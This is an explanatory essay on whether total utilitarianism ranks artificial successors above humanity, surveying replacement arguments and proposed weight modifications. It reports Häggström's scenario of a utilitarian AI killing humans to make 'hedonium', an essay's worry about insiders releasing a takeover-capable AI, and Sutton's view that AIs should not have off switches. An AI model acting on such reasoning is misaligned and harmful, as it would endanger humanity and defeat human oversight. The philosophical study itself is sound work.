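# Modifying utilitarianism so that it does not rank humanity's artificial successors above humanity

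## The utilitarian sum and five tests for a modification

Utilitarianism is a family of moral theories on which what ultimately matters is welfare, meaning how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Its classic proponents were Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick. In its best-known version, total utilitarianism, the right act is the one that produces the greatest sum of welfare, counting everyone equally. Utilitarians disagree about what welfare consists in (pleasure, satisfied preferences, or a list of goods such as friendship and knowledge), but calculating the sum requires only a number for each life.

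Total utilitarianism gives no species special weight. If humans make artificial minds that have welfare, it counts in the sum the same as anyone's. Successors are minds of this kind that could take humanity's place. Replacement is an outcome in which they exist instead of humans, whether because humans are killed, stop having children, or lose the resources they live on. Nobody yet knows whether an artificial mind can have welfare. But if some could, and if they turned resources into welfare far better than humans do, the greatest sum would come from giving them all the resources, even if humanity ended. Some philosophers accept this conclusion, and some think it doesn't require changing the theory. Others have proposed modifications, which are changes to the theory meant to stop it from favouring replacement.

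### The sum and its parts

Take every being that ever lives in some outcome and give each one a number, w, for its lifetime welfare. Total utilitarianism values the outcome at

V = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

and requires people to bring about the available outcome with the highest V. The philosopher Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, described the procedure as a table. Each row is a policy, each column is an individual, each cell holds the welfare that the individual gets under that policy, and the utilitarian picks the row with the largest sum. Suppose one policy gives three beings 5 each, while a rival policy gives two of them 1 and the other 20. The sums are 15 and 22, so the rival wins, though two of the three lose by it.

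Adding up the numbers requires a zero point and a common scale for comparing beings. Greaves notes in *Population axiology* that the total is well defined only once someone has fixed the zero, and that philosophers usually put it where a life becomes worth living. Without a zero, we could not tell whether an extra being raises or lowers the sum. A being's choices alone cannot supply the common scale, because multiplying all the numbers that describe its preferences by ten would not change what it chooses. Philosophers still dispute how to compare welfare between two humans, let alone between a human and a machine.

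The online textbook chapter *Types of Utilitarianism* lists four elements that utilitarian theories share, and all of them show in the formula.

- Only welfare counts. The formula has no entry for justice, beauty, kept promises or the survival of a species, except through their effects on somebody's welfare.
- Everyone's welfare counts equally. Every w has the same coefficient, which is one. Mulgan, in *Utilitarianism*, draws out what this means for animals: a human may enjoy a symphony more than a spider can enjoy anything, but a spider that took the same pleasure in Mozart as a human does would add just as much to the sum.
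- Welfare adds up. A gain to one being can make good a loss to another, and improving five lives by some amount is five times as good as improving one life by that amount. In the total version, a new being with a good life also raises the sum.
- The best outcome is the one to produce. This step turns a ranking of outcomes into an instruction.

The first three elements belong to axiology, the theory of which outcomes are better than others, and the last belongs to the theory of what one ought to do. Greaves notes that any plausible ethics needs an axiology, even one that limits how far people must pursue the good. So a person can agree that one outcome is better than another and still deny that anyone may bring about the better one.

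V is also the same number whoever works it out, which makes the theory agent-neutral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* uses a phone call to illustrate the difference between agent-neutral and agent-relative reasons. If the reason to phone a friend is that the call would make someone happy, there is just as much reason to call an equally lonely stranger. If the reason is that the call would make the caller's *own friend* happy, it is agent-relative, because it depends on who is acting. A parent's reason to favour their own child is also agent-relative.

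The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* divides classic utilitarianism more finely, into eleven claims, and notes that most pairs of them are logically independent. A theorist can therefore drop the claim that everyone counts equally, for example, and keep the summation. Utilitarians have historically answered objections this way.

### The utility monster and the super-beneficiary

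Nozick made the best-known objection to the sum. He imagined a "utility monster", a being whose w rises by far more than other people's w falls whenever they sacrifice something to it. The sum is therefore highest when the monster has everything, so the theory seems to require that everyone "be sacrificed in the monster's maw", which Nozick took to be plainly unacceptable. He added that people might stand to animals as the monster stands to people.

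Defenders of utilitarianism have doubted that anyone can really imagine such a creature. Chappell, in *Negative Utility Monsters*, suggests that there may be a limit to how good a single life can be. Fifty more good years for certain seem better than a coin flip between a hundred and instant death, which would be strange if a hundred years were worth twice as much as fifty. Readers of Nozick may therefore be picturing a creature only somewhat happier than they are, and judging, correctly, that it would be terrible to sacrifice everyone to it. Chappell also changes the case so that the monster starts in torment, and a resource that would spare a human one week of mild suffering would spare the monster a year of agony. Giving it resources that belong to nobody then looks right rather than absurd.

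This is a good reply to the complaint that one individual's interests should never outweigh everyone else's. It is much weaker when there are many individuals, because limiting the value of each life does not limit the sum. Derek Parfit, the philosopher whose work shaped modern population ethics, granted that a life millions of times better than the best human life is hard to imagine. But he saw that a very large number of lives could produce an equally large sum, and such a number is not hard to conceive.

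Artificial minds could be both numerous and efficient at turning resources into welfare. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) dropped the word "monster" because they considered it a slur on beings that might live extraordinarily good lives. They introduced the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that derives far more welfare from a unit of resources than a human can. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life, so the digital minds could have far more total welfare without any of them being happier than a human.

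Shulman and Bostrom distinguish a super-beneficiary, which derives a great deal of welfare from the resources it uses, from a "super-patient", whose moral status is higher than a human's. Some philosophers, including Shelly Kagan, hold that an interest should count for more or less according to the status of whoever has it. A being's moral weight is the number by which its welfare is multiplied before being added to the sum, and a super-patient has a large one. Total utilitarianism gives every being a weight of one, so super-beneficiaries alone are enough to make it rank artificial successors above humanity.

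### A formula with room for changes

A slightly longer formula makes it easy to see where a modification acts:

V = Σ mᵢ · f(wᵢ), summed over every being i in C

Here C is the set of beings that count, wᵢ is the welfare of being i, f is a curve that converts welfare into value, and mᵢ is the moral weight of being i. Total utilitarianism uses the simplest version of each.

| Question | Place in the formula | Setting in total utilitarianism |
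|---|---|---|
| Whose welfare counts? | C | every being that ever lives |
| How much does it count? | mᵢ | 1 for everyone |
| How does it add up? | f and the summation sign | f(w) = w, in a plain sum |
| From whose standpoint? | whether C or mᵢ varies with the agent | the same for every agent |
| Within what limits? | outside the formula | none |

For example, if f is the square root, a life with welfare 100 contributes 10 and a life with welfare 10,000 contributes 100, so a hundredfold advantage in welfare becomes a tenfold advantage in value. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that several well-known rivals of the total view differ from it only in the choice of f. They call such theories additive because they convert each being's welfare and then add the results. Ranking outcomes by average welfare requires replacing the sum itself, because a new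 life's effect on the average depends on how everyone else is faring, and no choice of f can reproduce that.

If the weights depend on the agent, there is no longer a single V, so a human and a successor could each calculate the sum correctly and still rank the same two futures in opposite orders.

Limits outside the formula leave the formula for V unchanged but restrict what people may do to increase V. Nozick called such restrictions side constraints. On his view, a human being may not be used or sacrificed for the benefit of others, and this prohibition is not a quantity to be weighed against other quantities.

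The economist John Harsanyi proved in the 1950s that, under certain assumptions, the right way to combine individuals' welfare is a weighted sum. But as Shulman and Bostrom point out in a note, his theorem does not determine the weights. The claim that every weight equals one is a moral premise, so someone who changes it makes no mathematical error, though the change may still be morally mistaken.

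### Five tests

The first test is whether a modification blocks replacement at all. Shrinking the successors' advantage is not enough: if a thousandfold lead in value becomes a twofold lead, the ranking is what it was. It also matters how much a modification delivers. It might make replacement worse than a future with humans in it, or merely not better, or better but forbidden. And replacement can come about in several ways. A ban on killing does nothing about a humanity that dwindles because it can no longer afford to eat. (For those who accept replacement, of course, this test has no force, and they will press the other four.)

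The second test is consistency. A ranking should contain no cycles. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a small fee for each exchange and end up with the option they started with and less money. The order of two options also should not depend on a third that nobody would choose. A town violates this requirement if it prefers a library to a swimming pool, then switches to the pool on learning that it could also build a car park. Plain total utilitarianism meets both requirements because it gives each outcome one number, independently of the other options, and ranks outcomes by those numbers.

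This kind of dependence is easy to confuse with a failure of separability. Tarsney and Thomas call an axiology separable if a comparison of two outcomes can ignore everybody whom the choice leaves unaffected. A theory on which the value of a birth today depends on how happy the long-dead were is not separable. That is peculiar and may count against the theory, but it involves no cycle and no irrelevant option. Some peculiarity is unavoidable. Greaves surveys theorems proving that no ranking of populations of different sizes can satisfy every principle that seems compelling at first sight. Total utilitarianism has odd implications too, since it ranks a vast population of lives barely worth living above a small population of excellent ones. An odd verdict is therefore a drawback to weigh against other drawbacks, while a cycle is a more serious fault.

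The third test is whether the advice stays the same once successors exist. Shulman and Bostrom ask separately how we should view the prospect of creating super-beneficiaries and how we should respond if they are already here, perhaps in great numbers. An arrangement that looks fair in advance can be hard to defend afterwards. In an example from Nozick, a couple who have reached their permitted number of children propose to have one more and dispose of it at the age of three, arguing that otherwise the child would not exist at all. Nozick answers that a person, once alive, has claims even against the people who made them. If a modification protects humanity only until the first successor exists, anyone who wants humanity replaced can end that protection by building one.

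Fourth, there should be a reason for the modification besides the wish to avoid the conclusion. Anyone free to choose C, m and f can write a formula that ranks humans highest. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on consequentialism mentions the theory that an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas. That theory is well defined, but nobody has reason to believe it. In *Group prioritarianism*, Hong (2024) accepts this requirement for his own attempt to save humanity from replacement, and looks for support in judgements about fairness and diversity that people hold anyway.

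Such support may be harder to find than it seems. Nozick compares a moral theory that forbids sacrificing a human for any purpose with one that allows it only for the sake of a higher kind of being. Since humans have never met a higher kind of being, both theories have the same implications for every case anyone has faced. Ordinary moral experience therefore fits both equally well, and can't help us choose between them once higher beings exist.

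The last test is what happens if everyone, including the successors, adopts the modification. One danger is that a rule can defeat itself. Suppose that two parents can each give either 1 unit of welfare to their own child or 3 units to the other's. If both favour their own child, each child gets 1 unit instead of the 3 they would get if neither parent did. Parfit (1979), in *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?*, argued that agent-relative theories can defeat themselves in this way, but that a theory that gives everyone the same aim cannot. He later called a theory directly collectively self-defeating when it is certain that, if all of us successfully follow it, the aims it gives each of us will be "worse achieved" than if none of us had (quoted in Adams, 1989, *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*).

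The other danger is that a rule giving more moral weight to beings with higher faculties could favor humanity's successors over humans. Nozick imagines visitors from another planet who say they have passed through fourteen stages of moral development beyond ours and can now see that humans may be sacrificed for the visitors' welfare. A human who has argued for the rule would have little basis for objecting.

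Shulman and Bostrom propose the reverse check, which asks whether we would endorse the same rule for beings who are not digital. They imagine that humans could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor. Societies would surely restrict how fast people could reproduce, perhaps by making parents post a bond to cover each child's needs. So a similar restriction on digital minds that copy themselves need not be prejudice against machines.

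## The argument that utilitarianism favours replacing humanity

The plainest reason to expect super-beneficiaries is that digital minds are easy to copy, which also makes limits on their reproduction worth considering. Humans need nine months to produce a baby and many more years to raise it, whereas a computer can copy a fully developed mind as soon as somebody pays for the hardware. Shulman and Bostrom think the population of digital minds could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as the human population does in several centuries.

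### Why machine minds could be super-beneficiaries

Shulman and Bostrom list nine routes to superhuman welfare, including copying and a lower cost of living. A digital mind doesn't age or catch diseases, and its virtual goods would probably cost much less than the houses and cars that humans want. Both advantages hold on almost any theory of welfare, because they increase the number of lives that a given budget can support, whatever makes those lives good.

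Computer chips run millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a humanlike digital mind might think thousands of times faster than a human and experience thousands of years in one calendar year. Shulman and Bostrom hold that experienced time is the right measure of how much welfare a longer life brings. Hong points out that not everyone agrees, so the argument from speed is less secure than the argument from copying.

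If welfare consists in pleasure, a designer could also improve on the way human brains produce it. Our pleasures fade with repetition, and evolution tied them to whatever helped our ancestors reproduce. Evolution may also have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures. A fire can end all of an animal's chances of reproducing within moments, but no single meal or mating brings a comparable gain, so extreme pain was more useful than extreme pleasure. A designer building a mind from scratch could leave out boredom and make the mind's pleasures at least as intense as the worst human pains.

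If welfare instead consists in satisfied preferences, the designer could make minds that want very little. Shulman and Bostrom give the examples of a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars and one that wants a particular red button pressed at least once. Some philosophers would exclude such preferences as unreasonable, but virtual reality could also satisfy preferences for love, knowledge and achievement with few resources. And if welfare is a list of objective goods, a digital mind could perhaps have more and deeper friendships than a human can, and keep them up for far longer.

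If a mind's welfare grows more slowly than its use of resources as it gets bigger, the best use of resources is a vast number of tiny minds, and if welfare grows faster, the best use is a few giant ones. Human-sized minds would be the most efficient only if welfare happened to grow faster than resource use up to our size and more slowly beyond it, which would be quite a coincidence.

Any of these routes might fail, but the argument needs only one, so the list as a whole is more persuasive than any single item on it. All of them assume that digital minds can have welfare. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), a commentary on a proposal to build successors in case humanity dies out, describes a world with no conscious beings, full of programs that keep advancing science and culture. Such a world probably would not contain much of value. Few people would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker,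 even one who played the piano brilliantly. Someone who thinks welfare is just the satisfaction of preferences might disagree, since a machine could have preferences without being conscious. On other views of welfare, the argument requires the successors to be conscious.

### From one replacement to a hundred

Suppose that they are conscious, and that they do turn resources into welfare better than we do. Hong shows how to get from there to a world without humans in small steps. His argument has four premises:

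1. The resources that sustain one happy human could sustain ten successors instead.
2. Each of those successors would have 100 times the human's welfare.
3. Replacing one happy human with ten such successors, and leaving everyone else as they were, makes the population better. Hong calls this principle Beneficent Replacement.
4. "Better than" is transitive, meaning that if B is better than A and C is better than B, then C is better than A.

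Hong imagines a future in which 100 humans, each with a welfare of 1, use all the resources in the universe. Hong admits that 100 is an underestimate. The humans are replaced one at a time, and each replacement removes 1 from total welfare and adds 1,000.

| Replacements made | Humans | Successors | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 99 | 10 | 1,099 |
| 50 | 50 | 500 | 50,050 |
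| 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

Beneficent Replacement implies that each population in the sequence is better than the one before it. Since "better than" is transitive, the last population is better than all the others. So a world of successors alone is better than a world of humans or any mixture of the two.

The total view would favour replacement even if these numbers were far less generous. If one human's resources supported just two successors, each only as happy as the human, every replacement would still add 1 to the total and the sequence would still end with no humans. But the argument depends on scarcity. On the total view, the only reason to replace a happy human is that the same food, land and energy could support more happiness in others. With unlimited resources, the highest total would include the 100 humans as well as the successors, because each human life adds something.

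Total utilitarians must accept Beneficent Replacement because each replacement raises total welfare, and Hong argues that most rival theories of welfare imply it too. Giving up transitivity would allow cyclic preferences, which a trader could exploit to drain someone's money. Anyone who wants to resist the conclusion while granting the facts about successors should therefore look for at least one replacement that is not an improvement. For example, someone could consistently welcome the first ninety-nine replacements and object only to the loss of the last human.

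The sequence only ranks outcomes, but utilitarians also hold that people should produce the best one. Shulman and Bostrom consider a world in which super-beneficiaries already exist and everybody complies with the theory. Once humans are no longer useful in that world, a simple utilitarianism implies that we ought to "transfer all resources to super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish". Shulman and Bostrom themselves recommend a compromise that keeps some resources for humans.

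### Shiller's argument from duties to the future

The case for replacing humanity need not depend on adding up welfare. The philosopher Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, defended replacement without relying on the total view or on any other account of why future welfare matters.

Shiller starts by assuming that we will be able to make artificial minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, including in their capacity to fall in love or be moved by a theorem. Shiller also assumes that it will be fairly easy to make them without our defects, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.

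Shiller then considers what we owe to people who don't exist yet. Suppose we burn cheap fuel for our own comfort and leave behind a hot, poor world. Over time, this policy will change who meets whom and when they have children, so the people in that world would never have been born under a cleaner policy. If their lives are worth living, we haven't made any of them worse off. Most of us still think burning the fuel would be wrong. He expresses this judgement as the Future Nonmaleficence Principle: we should not improve our own welfare at a far greater cost to future generations, even if our choice affects who will exist.

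His argument for replacement requires the positive counterpart, the Future Beneficence Principle. It states that we should greatly improve the welfare of future generations where we can do so at comparatively little sacrifice to ourselves, again even if our choice affects who will exist. Shiller thinks we must accept both principles or neither, though many people would accept a duty not to spoil the future and resist a duty to improve it.

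One way to separate them is to say that doing harm is worse than allowing it, a distinction Shiller considers dubious. Another is to say that we may not lower people's welfare but needn't raise it. This works when a particular person's welfare goes up or down. Here, though, each choice produces different people, so "lowering welfare" can only mean choosing a future with less welfare over one with more, and declining to improve the future does that too. A third is to say that we mustn't make the future worse than the course history is already on, but Shiller doubts that there is any such course when the whole shape of the future depends on what we choose.

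He also points out that most policies with large effects on the far future will do some harm and some good there. If we had reason to avoid the harm but no reason to bring about the good, we could hardly adopt any of these policies.

Artificial creatures could live much better lives than human children, and the resources that support one human could go further if we used them to support artificial minds. Given the beneficence principle, Shiller concludes that once such creatures are possible, we should "engineer the extinction of the human race". He proposes doing this without force or suicide, with each human generation smaller than the last until the artificial one has taken over. The last humans would have their artificial offspring for company. Shiller thinks replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing", but he leaves open whether refusing would be wrong, because people may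 have a right to choose what kind of children to have.

Shiller considers several objections. One is that struggle and imperfection make life meaningful. He replies that we could build successors with the right amount of both, and that it would be surprising if humans already had exactly that amount. Another is that we could improve humans instead. He expects this to be harder than starting afresh, and even a perfected human would need farmland and living space that an artificial mind could do without. He also responds to an objection based on the value of diversity, and allows that a token number of humans might remain for its sake. In a footnote, he suggests it is about as plausible that we should also replace all the animals on Earth.

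The argument seems weakest at the phrase "comparatively low cost to ourselves". Shiller counts the comfort of the last human generations as the cost, and argues that it need not be high. But people care about more than their comfort. Someone who would give up a great deal to prevent the end of humanity will not consider that end a low cost, and in that case the beneficence principle doesn't tell them to accept it. Shiller answers that attachment to our species is understandable but resembles familiar biases in favour of one's own sex or race. He may be right, but that needs its own argument, because some attachments, such as a parent's to a child, aren't usually thought of as biases.

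### Killing everyone for a slightly better world

In Shiller's scenario humanity dies out peacefully, but total utilitarianism doesn't require the extinction to be peaceful. *The World Destruction Argument* (Knutsson 2019) discusses two cases that illustrate this.

In *Suboptimal Earth*, someone is able to wipe out humanity, or every sentient creature on the planet, and put new beings in their place, possibly sentient machines, so that the future contains more total welfare. In *Suboptimal Paradise*, the world has already become a paradise without suffering, and someone can kill everyone there and replace them with beings who have more total welfare. Utilitarianism implies that the replacement would be right in both cases, even if the gain in welfare is very small.

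In the paradise case, the victims' lives were wonderful and the improvement might be slight, so the killing can't be excused on the grounds that they were badly off or that the stakes were astronomical. Knutsson also quotes a 1984 version by the philosopher Dale Jamieson, in which the newcomers are only as happy as the people they replace. Total happiness is then the same either way, and since utilitarians regard any act with the highest available total as right, they cannot object to the killing.

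Knutsson used these cases to defend negative utilitarianism, not to refute ordinary utilitarianism. According to negative utilitarianism, the right act is whichever one leaves the least suffering. Since the 1950s, critics have objected that this theory would require someone to kill everybody painlessly, because the dead don't suffer. Many of these critics preferred ordinary utilitarianism. Knutsson replies that ordinary utilitarianism has an equally bad implication, so the objection is no reason to prefer it to negative utilitarianism.

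At one point Knutsson goes further and argues that the ordinary utilitarian's killing is worse than the negative utilitarian's. We often accept killing that prevents something bad, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots an attacker, but there is no such precedent for killing in order to create additional happy beings. This seems to describe accurately what most people feel, though Knutsson also believes that positive welfare doesn't exist, and readers who disagree may find the comparison less clear. His case for parity between the two theories doesn't depend on that belief. Both killings follow from the theories' definitions, and if utilitarians reply that killing would hardly ever be the best option in practice, negative utilitarians can give the same reply.

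### Killing, fading out and losing resources

Hong's sequence does not specify how the humans disappear. They might be killed (as in Knutsson's cases), allowed to fade out (as Shiller proposes), or left without resources, and these possibilities call for different objections.

Replacement by killing is the easiest kind to object to. If a woman with forty good years ahead of her is killed, a utilitarian counts the loss of forty years of welfare. But the utilitarian counts no further loss to her, and a large enough gain elsewhere will make up for it. Her refusal makes no separate difference. Anyone who thinks a person's refusal can settle the matter can therefore object to *Suboptimal Paradise* without saying which world is better.

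The objection that killing is wrong doesn't apply if humanity dies out by choice, because nobody dies early and nobody's wishes are overridden. Anyone who still objects must claim that a future without humans is worse than one with them, or that people have reasons to continue their species even when the alternative is better. Both claims are much more controversial than the claim that killing people is wrong.

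Humans could lose their resources even in a society that had never heard of utilitarianism. Suppose that AI has put most humans out of work and a government pays everyone an equal basic income. There are 100 citizens, each needs 1,000 a month to live, and the fund pays out 100,000 a month. Then 900 digital minds, which can live on 10 a month, become citizens too. The equal share drops to 100, which is ten times what a digital mind needs but a tenth of what a human needs. Shulman and Bostrom, who describe the general problem, point out that giving the money to whoever would benefit most would be worse for humans than sharing it equally, because money that could support a human for a day would instead support a digital mind for a year. Humans couldn't count on voting to change this, because the digital minds would have most of the votes.

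Equal payments, equal votes and the freedom to reproduce are enough to shift resources from humans to digital minds, so a person who rejects utilitarianism can still face this loss. Total utilitarianism adds the claim that humans have no grounds for complaint. On this view, if the digital minds gain more than the humans lose, the transfer is an improvement and people ought to make it.

A theory that ranks every future without humans below some available future with them would count against all three routes. One that only limits what people may do to one another could rule out the killing, and perhaps the seizure of property, but would give little reason to object if humanity stopped having children.

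### Who accepts the conclusion

Few philosophers have defended replacement outright, and those who have mostly defend the peaceful kind. Shiller defends peaceful replacement, but notes that others may read his argument as a reductio, showing that at least one of its assumptions must be false. The Swedish utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö took a similar position in a 2016 newspaper article, asking why we would not step down if we could make wiser, more peaceful beings who lived far better lives than ours. He pictured a starry sky in which "each light that twinkles towards you is a blissful robot". Knutsson, who translated the passage, adds that as far as he knows Tännsjö has never written favourably about killing people to bring this about.

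Others think the conclusion refutes utilitarianism. Nozick thought so about the case of his utility monster, and Hong treats the wrongness of the conclusion as a fixed point that a theory has to fit. Jamieson reported in 1984 that many philosophers had rejected total utilitarianism partly because it seemed to permit painlessly killing and replacing everyone. Both sides can agree that the conclusion follows from the premises. They disagree about whether to be more confident in the premises or in the wrongness of the conclusion, and the argument can't settle that.

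The argument might also matter because a machine could accept it and act on it. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, discusses a possibility that Bostrom raised in 2014. Suppose that there is an objectively true morality, that it is the kind of utilitarianism on which only pleasure counts, and that any sufficiently intelligent machine would discover it and act on it. Such a machine would have strong moral reasons to turn all the matter it could into "hedonium", whatever arrangement of matter yields the most pleasure per kilogram and second. Human brains produce pleasure far less efficiently, so the machine would kill us all. Häggström doubts that all these conditions hold. But the example shows that making an AI moral might not make it safe, because its safety would depend heavily on which morality it followed.

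*The standard case for delaying AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) are not impartial enough, because their usual case for delay rests on an unstated preference for the survival of our own species. A utilitarian could coherently want to delay AI for other reasons, such as the risk that the machines would lack consciousness or cause immense suffering.

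*Suicidal Compassion*, an essay published by AI Frontiers in September 2026, expresses the opposite fear. It describes utilitarians at AI companies as an insider threat and recommends eigenism, which weights concern for others by how closely connected they are to oneself. The essay grants that perhaps none of these people would endorse human extinction, but its concern is with trade-offs. For example, if the public voted to keep humans in charge for good, a utilitarian might see an enormous loss of future welfare and be tempted to release an AI that could take over.

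This worry is reasonable, but the evidence in the essay is thin. Much of it consists of personal and professional ties between AI companies and effective altruism, which don't show that anyone accepts total utilitarianism, let alone that they would risk human survival because of it. A utilitarian would also have a strong reason not to take that risk. Knutsson notes that a botched attempt to replace humanity could prevent vast amounts of welfare or create vast amounts of suffering, so a careful and peaceful approach to advanced AI is plausibly best even by utilitarian standards.

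AI Frontiers also distinguishes people who welcome AI successors because of the welfare the AIs would have from people who welcome them because the AIs would be more intelligent, or because they see succession as the next stage of evolution. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, belongs in the second group, since his reasons do not depend on how happy the machines would be. He has called succession to AI inevitable and said that we should not resist it. In remarks excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he compares AIs to children, whom no parent would want to control with an off switch, and says "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA".

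The difference between the two kinds of enthusiasm matters when the machines are brilliant but feel nothing. Someone who values intelligence for its own sake could be delighted if such machines inherited the universe. A utilitarian who thinks welfare requires consciousness would see this as a catastrophe, because total welfare from then on would be zero. Conversely, a galaxy of simple, blissful minds might please the utilitarian but hold little interest for someone who values intelligence. Changing the utilitarian formula therefore does not answer Sutton, whose view does not rely on it.

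In practice people often mix the two. Sigal Samuel's *The people who want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium in New York on creating a "worthy successor", attended by people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Its organiser, the market researcher Dan Faggella, spoke of humanity as a torch carrying the flame of consciousness, and asked whether AI might carry the flame further and have experiences of bliss that we could never dream of. That is at least partly an argument from welfare, although he made it to people who talk about cosmic evolution.

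Nobody knows how common either view is, and the figures in circulation all come from one AI researcher, Andrew Critch. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch (2024) estimated from conversations with hundreds of colleagues that more than 1% of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10%, feel okay with causing human extinction to serve other goals. AI Frontiers attributes a more detailed estimate to him, in which about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with extinction because AI will be morally superior and the universe better off, and about 5% because AI will be fitter for survival. If no one belongs to both groups, the total is 15%, which exceeds his earlier range. These are impressions, not survey results, and people who volunteer such opinions to a colleague known for worrying about extinction may not be typical of their field.

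## Giving more weight to one kind of being

A utilitarian who wants the sum to favor humans can multiply human welfare by a large number before adding it up, which gives humans a larger moral weight m in the formula than everyone else. Another option is to remove other kinds of being from C, the set of beings that count. Both changes are mathematically possible, but it is difficult to find a number that works, decide which kind of being should get it, and justify the choice.

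### Harsanyi's theorem

John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, the best-known mathematical argument for adding up welfare, does not prove that unequal weights are incoherent.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) derive the theorem with very little algebra in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. They assume that expected utility theory applies both to what is good for each individual and to what is good overall. On this theory, the value of a gamble is the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. They also assume a principle they call Ex-Ante Pareto: if one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

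Suppose that Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, and we want to know how good it would be to give Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry. Compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob his strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Bob his strawberry and Ann a coconut. Either way, Ann has an even chance of an apple and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry. The tosses are therefore equally good for each of them, and by Ex-Ante Pareto they are equally good overall. If we set the value of two coconuts at 0, it follows that giving both of them their fruit is worth exactly as much as giving Ann hers plus giving Bob his:

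value = a·w + s·v

Here a is how good an apple is for Ann on a scale from 0 (a coconut) to 1 (a banana), and s is how good a strawberry is for Bob on his own scale. The weight w is the overall value of moving Ann from a coconut to a banana, and v is the corresponding weight for Bob.

So overall value is a weighted sum, but the argument does not fix the weights w and v. They might be equal, or w might be nine times v. In the terms of *Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, everyone gets a vote but some votes may count for more.

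Gustafsson and Kowalczyk get equal weights by adding a Principle of Impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. Someone who gives humans extra weight can accept this principle when two humans swap welfare levels but reject it when a human and a successor do. But giving humans extra weight requires a common scale of welfare. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) points out that the theorem could not guarantee equal weights unless the units of welfare had independent meaning. Without such units, doubling a person's weight would be no different from doubling all the numbers on that person's scale.

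Harsanyi's theorem applies to outcomes that contain the same individuals, whereas replacing humanity changes who exists. Still, a weighted sum passes the consistency test for the same reason an unweighted sum does.

A weight of zero is harder to defend than a small one. Suppose that pressing a button would end the agony of a million successors without making anyone worse off. Ex-Ante Pareto implies that pressing it is better, but if successors have zero weight, pressing it is no better than not pressing it. Someone could avoid the contradiction by not counting successors as part of "everyone", but that amounts to saying that their agony doesn't matter. Holden Karnofsky, in *Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, observes that many of the biggest disputes about utilitarianism concern who counts as part of "everyone". He thinks utilitarians look right in hindsight to have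 spoken up for women, slaves and prisoners when others left them out.

### How large the weight must be

Hong's sequence replaces 100 humans one at a time. Each replacement loses 1 unit of welfare and gains 1,000. If human welfare has weight k, the loss counts as k units, so a replacement makes things worse only if k is greater than 1,000.

Suppose we choose a weight of 2,000. The world of 100 humans is then worth 200,000 and the world of successors is worth 100,000, so keeping the humans is better. If engineers then make successors ten times as efficient, the world of successors is worth 1,000,000, and replacing humanity is better under the same formula. To prevent this, the weight would have to exceed 10,000.

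We could raise the weight each time the technology improved, but humans would be the same as before, so the new number would reflect only the result we wanted. Alternatively, we could choose a weight so large that no improvement in the technology could ever outweigh it, but nobody knows how large that is. With a weight of 10,001, sparing one human a headache matters more than sparing 10,000 successors the same headache. If the weight favours humans over every other kind of being, sparing one human a pain also matters more than sparing 10,000 dogs an equal pain. Many people think a dog's pain counts for less than a human's, but few think it counts for that much less.

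Giving human welfare more weight also makes human misery count for more. If most human lives in some future were not worth living, a larger human weight would strengthen the case for ending them.

A finite weight doesn't lead to sharing either. If each further unit of resources does as much good as the last, then at a weight of 999 everything should go to successors, and at 1,001 everything should go to humans. It's hard to believe that the whole allocation could depend on such a small difference in a number that nobody knows how to measure.

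If human welfare had infinite weight, no advance in technology could make the welfare of successors outweigh it. Their welfare would matter only when two options were equally good for humans. But then sparing one human a pinprick would matter more than sparing a trillion successors a century of agony.

An infinite human weight also violates continuity, an axiom of the expected utility theory that Harsanyi assumes. Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C, with a high enough chance of A, is better than B. Let A be a world in which nobody suffers, B a world in which the successors are in agony and the humans are fine, and C a world in which one human suffers a pinprick and the successors are fine. With an infinite human weight, A is better than B and B is better than C. Yet no gamble between A and C is better than B, because even a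 one-in-a-trillion chance of the pinprick outweighs the certain agony. Almost everything people do carries some risk to a human, so in practice the successors' welfare would hardly ever affect a decision.

### Who would get the weight

If we settle on a large finite weight, we need a rule for who gets it, and the obvious rules disagree about some important cases. One is an uploaded human, a computer emulation of a particular person's brain detailed enough to think and feel as that person did. Another is a line of descendants who alter themselves a little in each generation. In the table, "persons" are beings that are self-conscious and at least minimally rational, and the severely impaired humans are those who will never be self-conscious or even minimally rational.

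| Who gets the extra weight | Infants and severely impaired humans | Animals | Uploaded humans | Altered descendants | Artificial successors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of our biological species | yes | no | no | up to some generation | no |
| Beings made of living tissue | yes | yes | no | while their brains stay biological | no |
| Persons | no | few, if any | yes | yes | yes, if self-conscious and rational |

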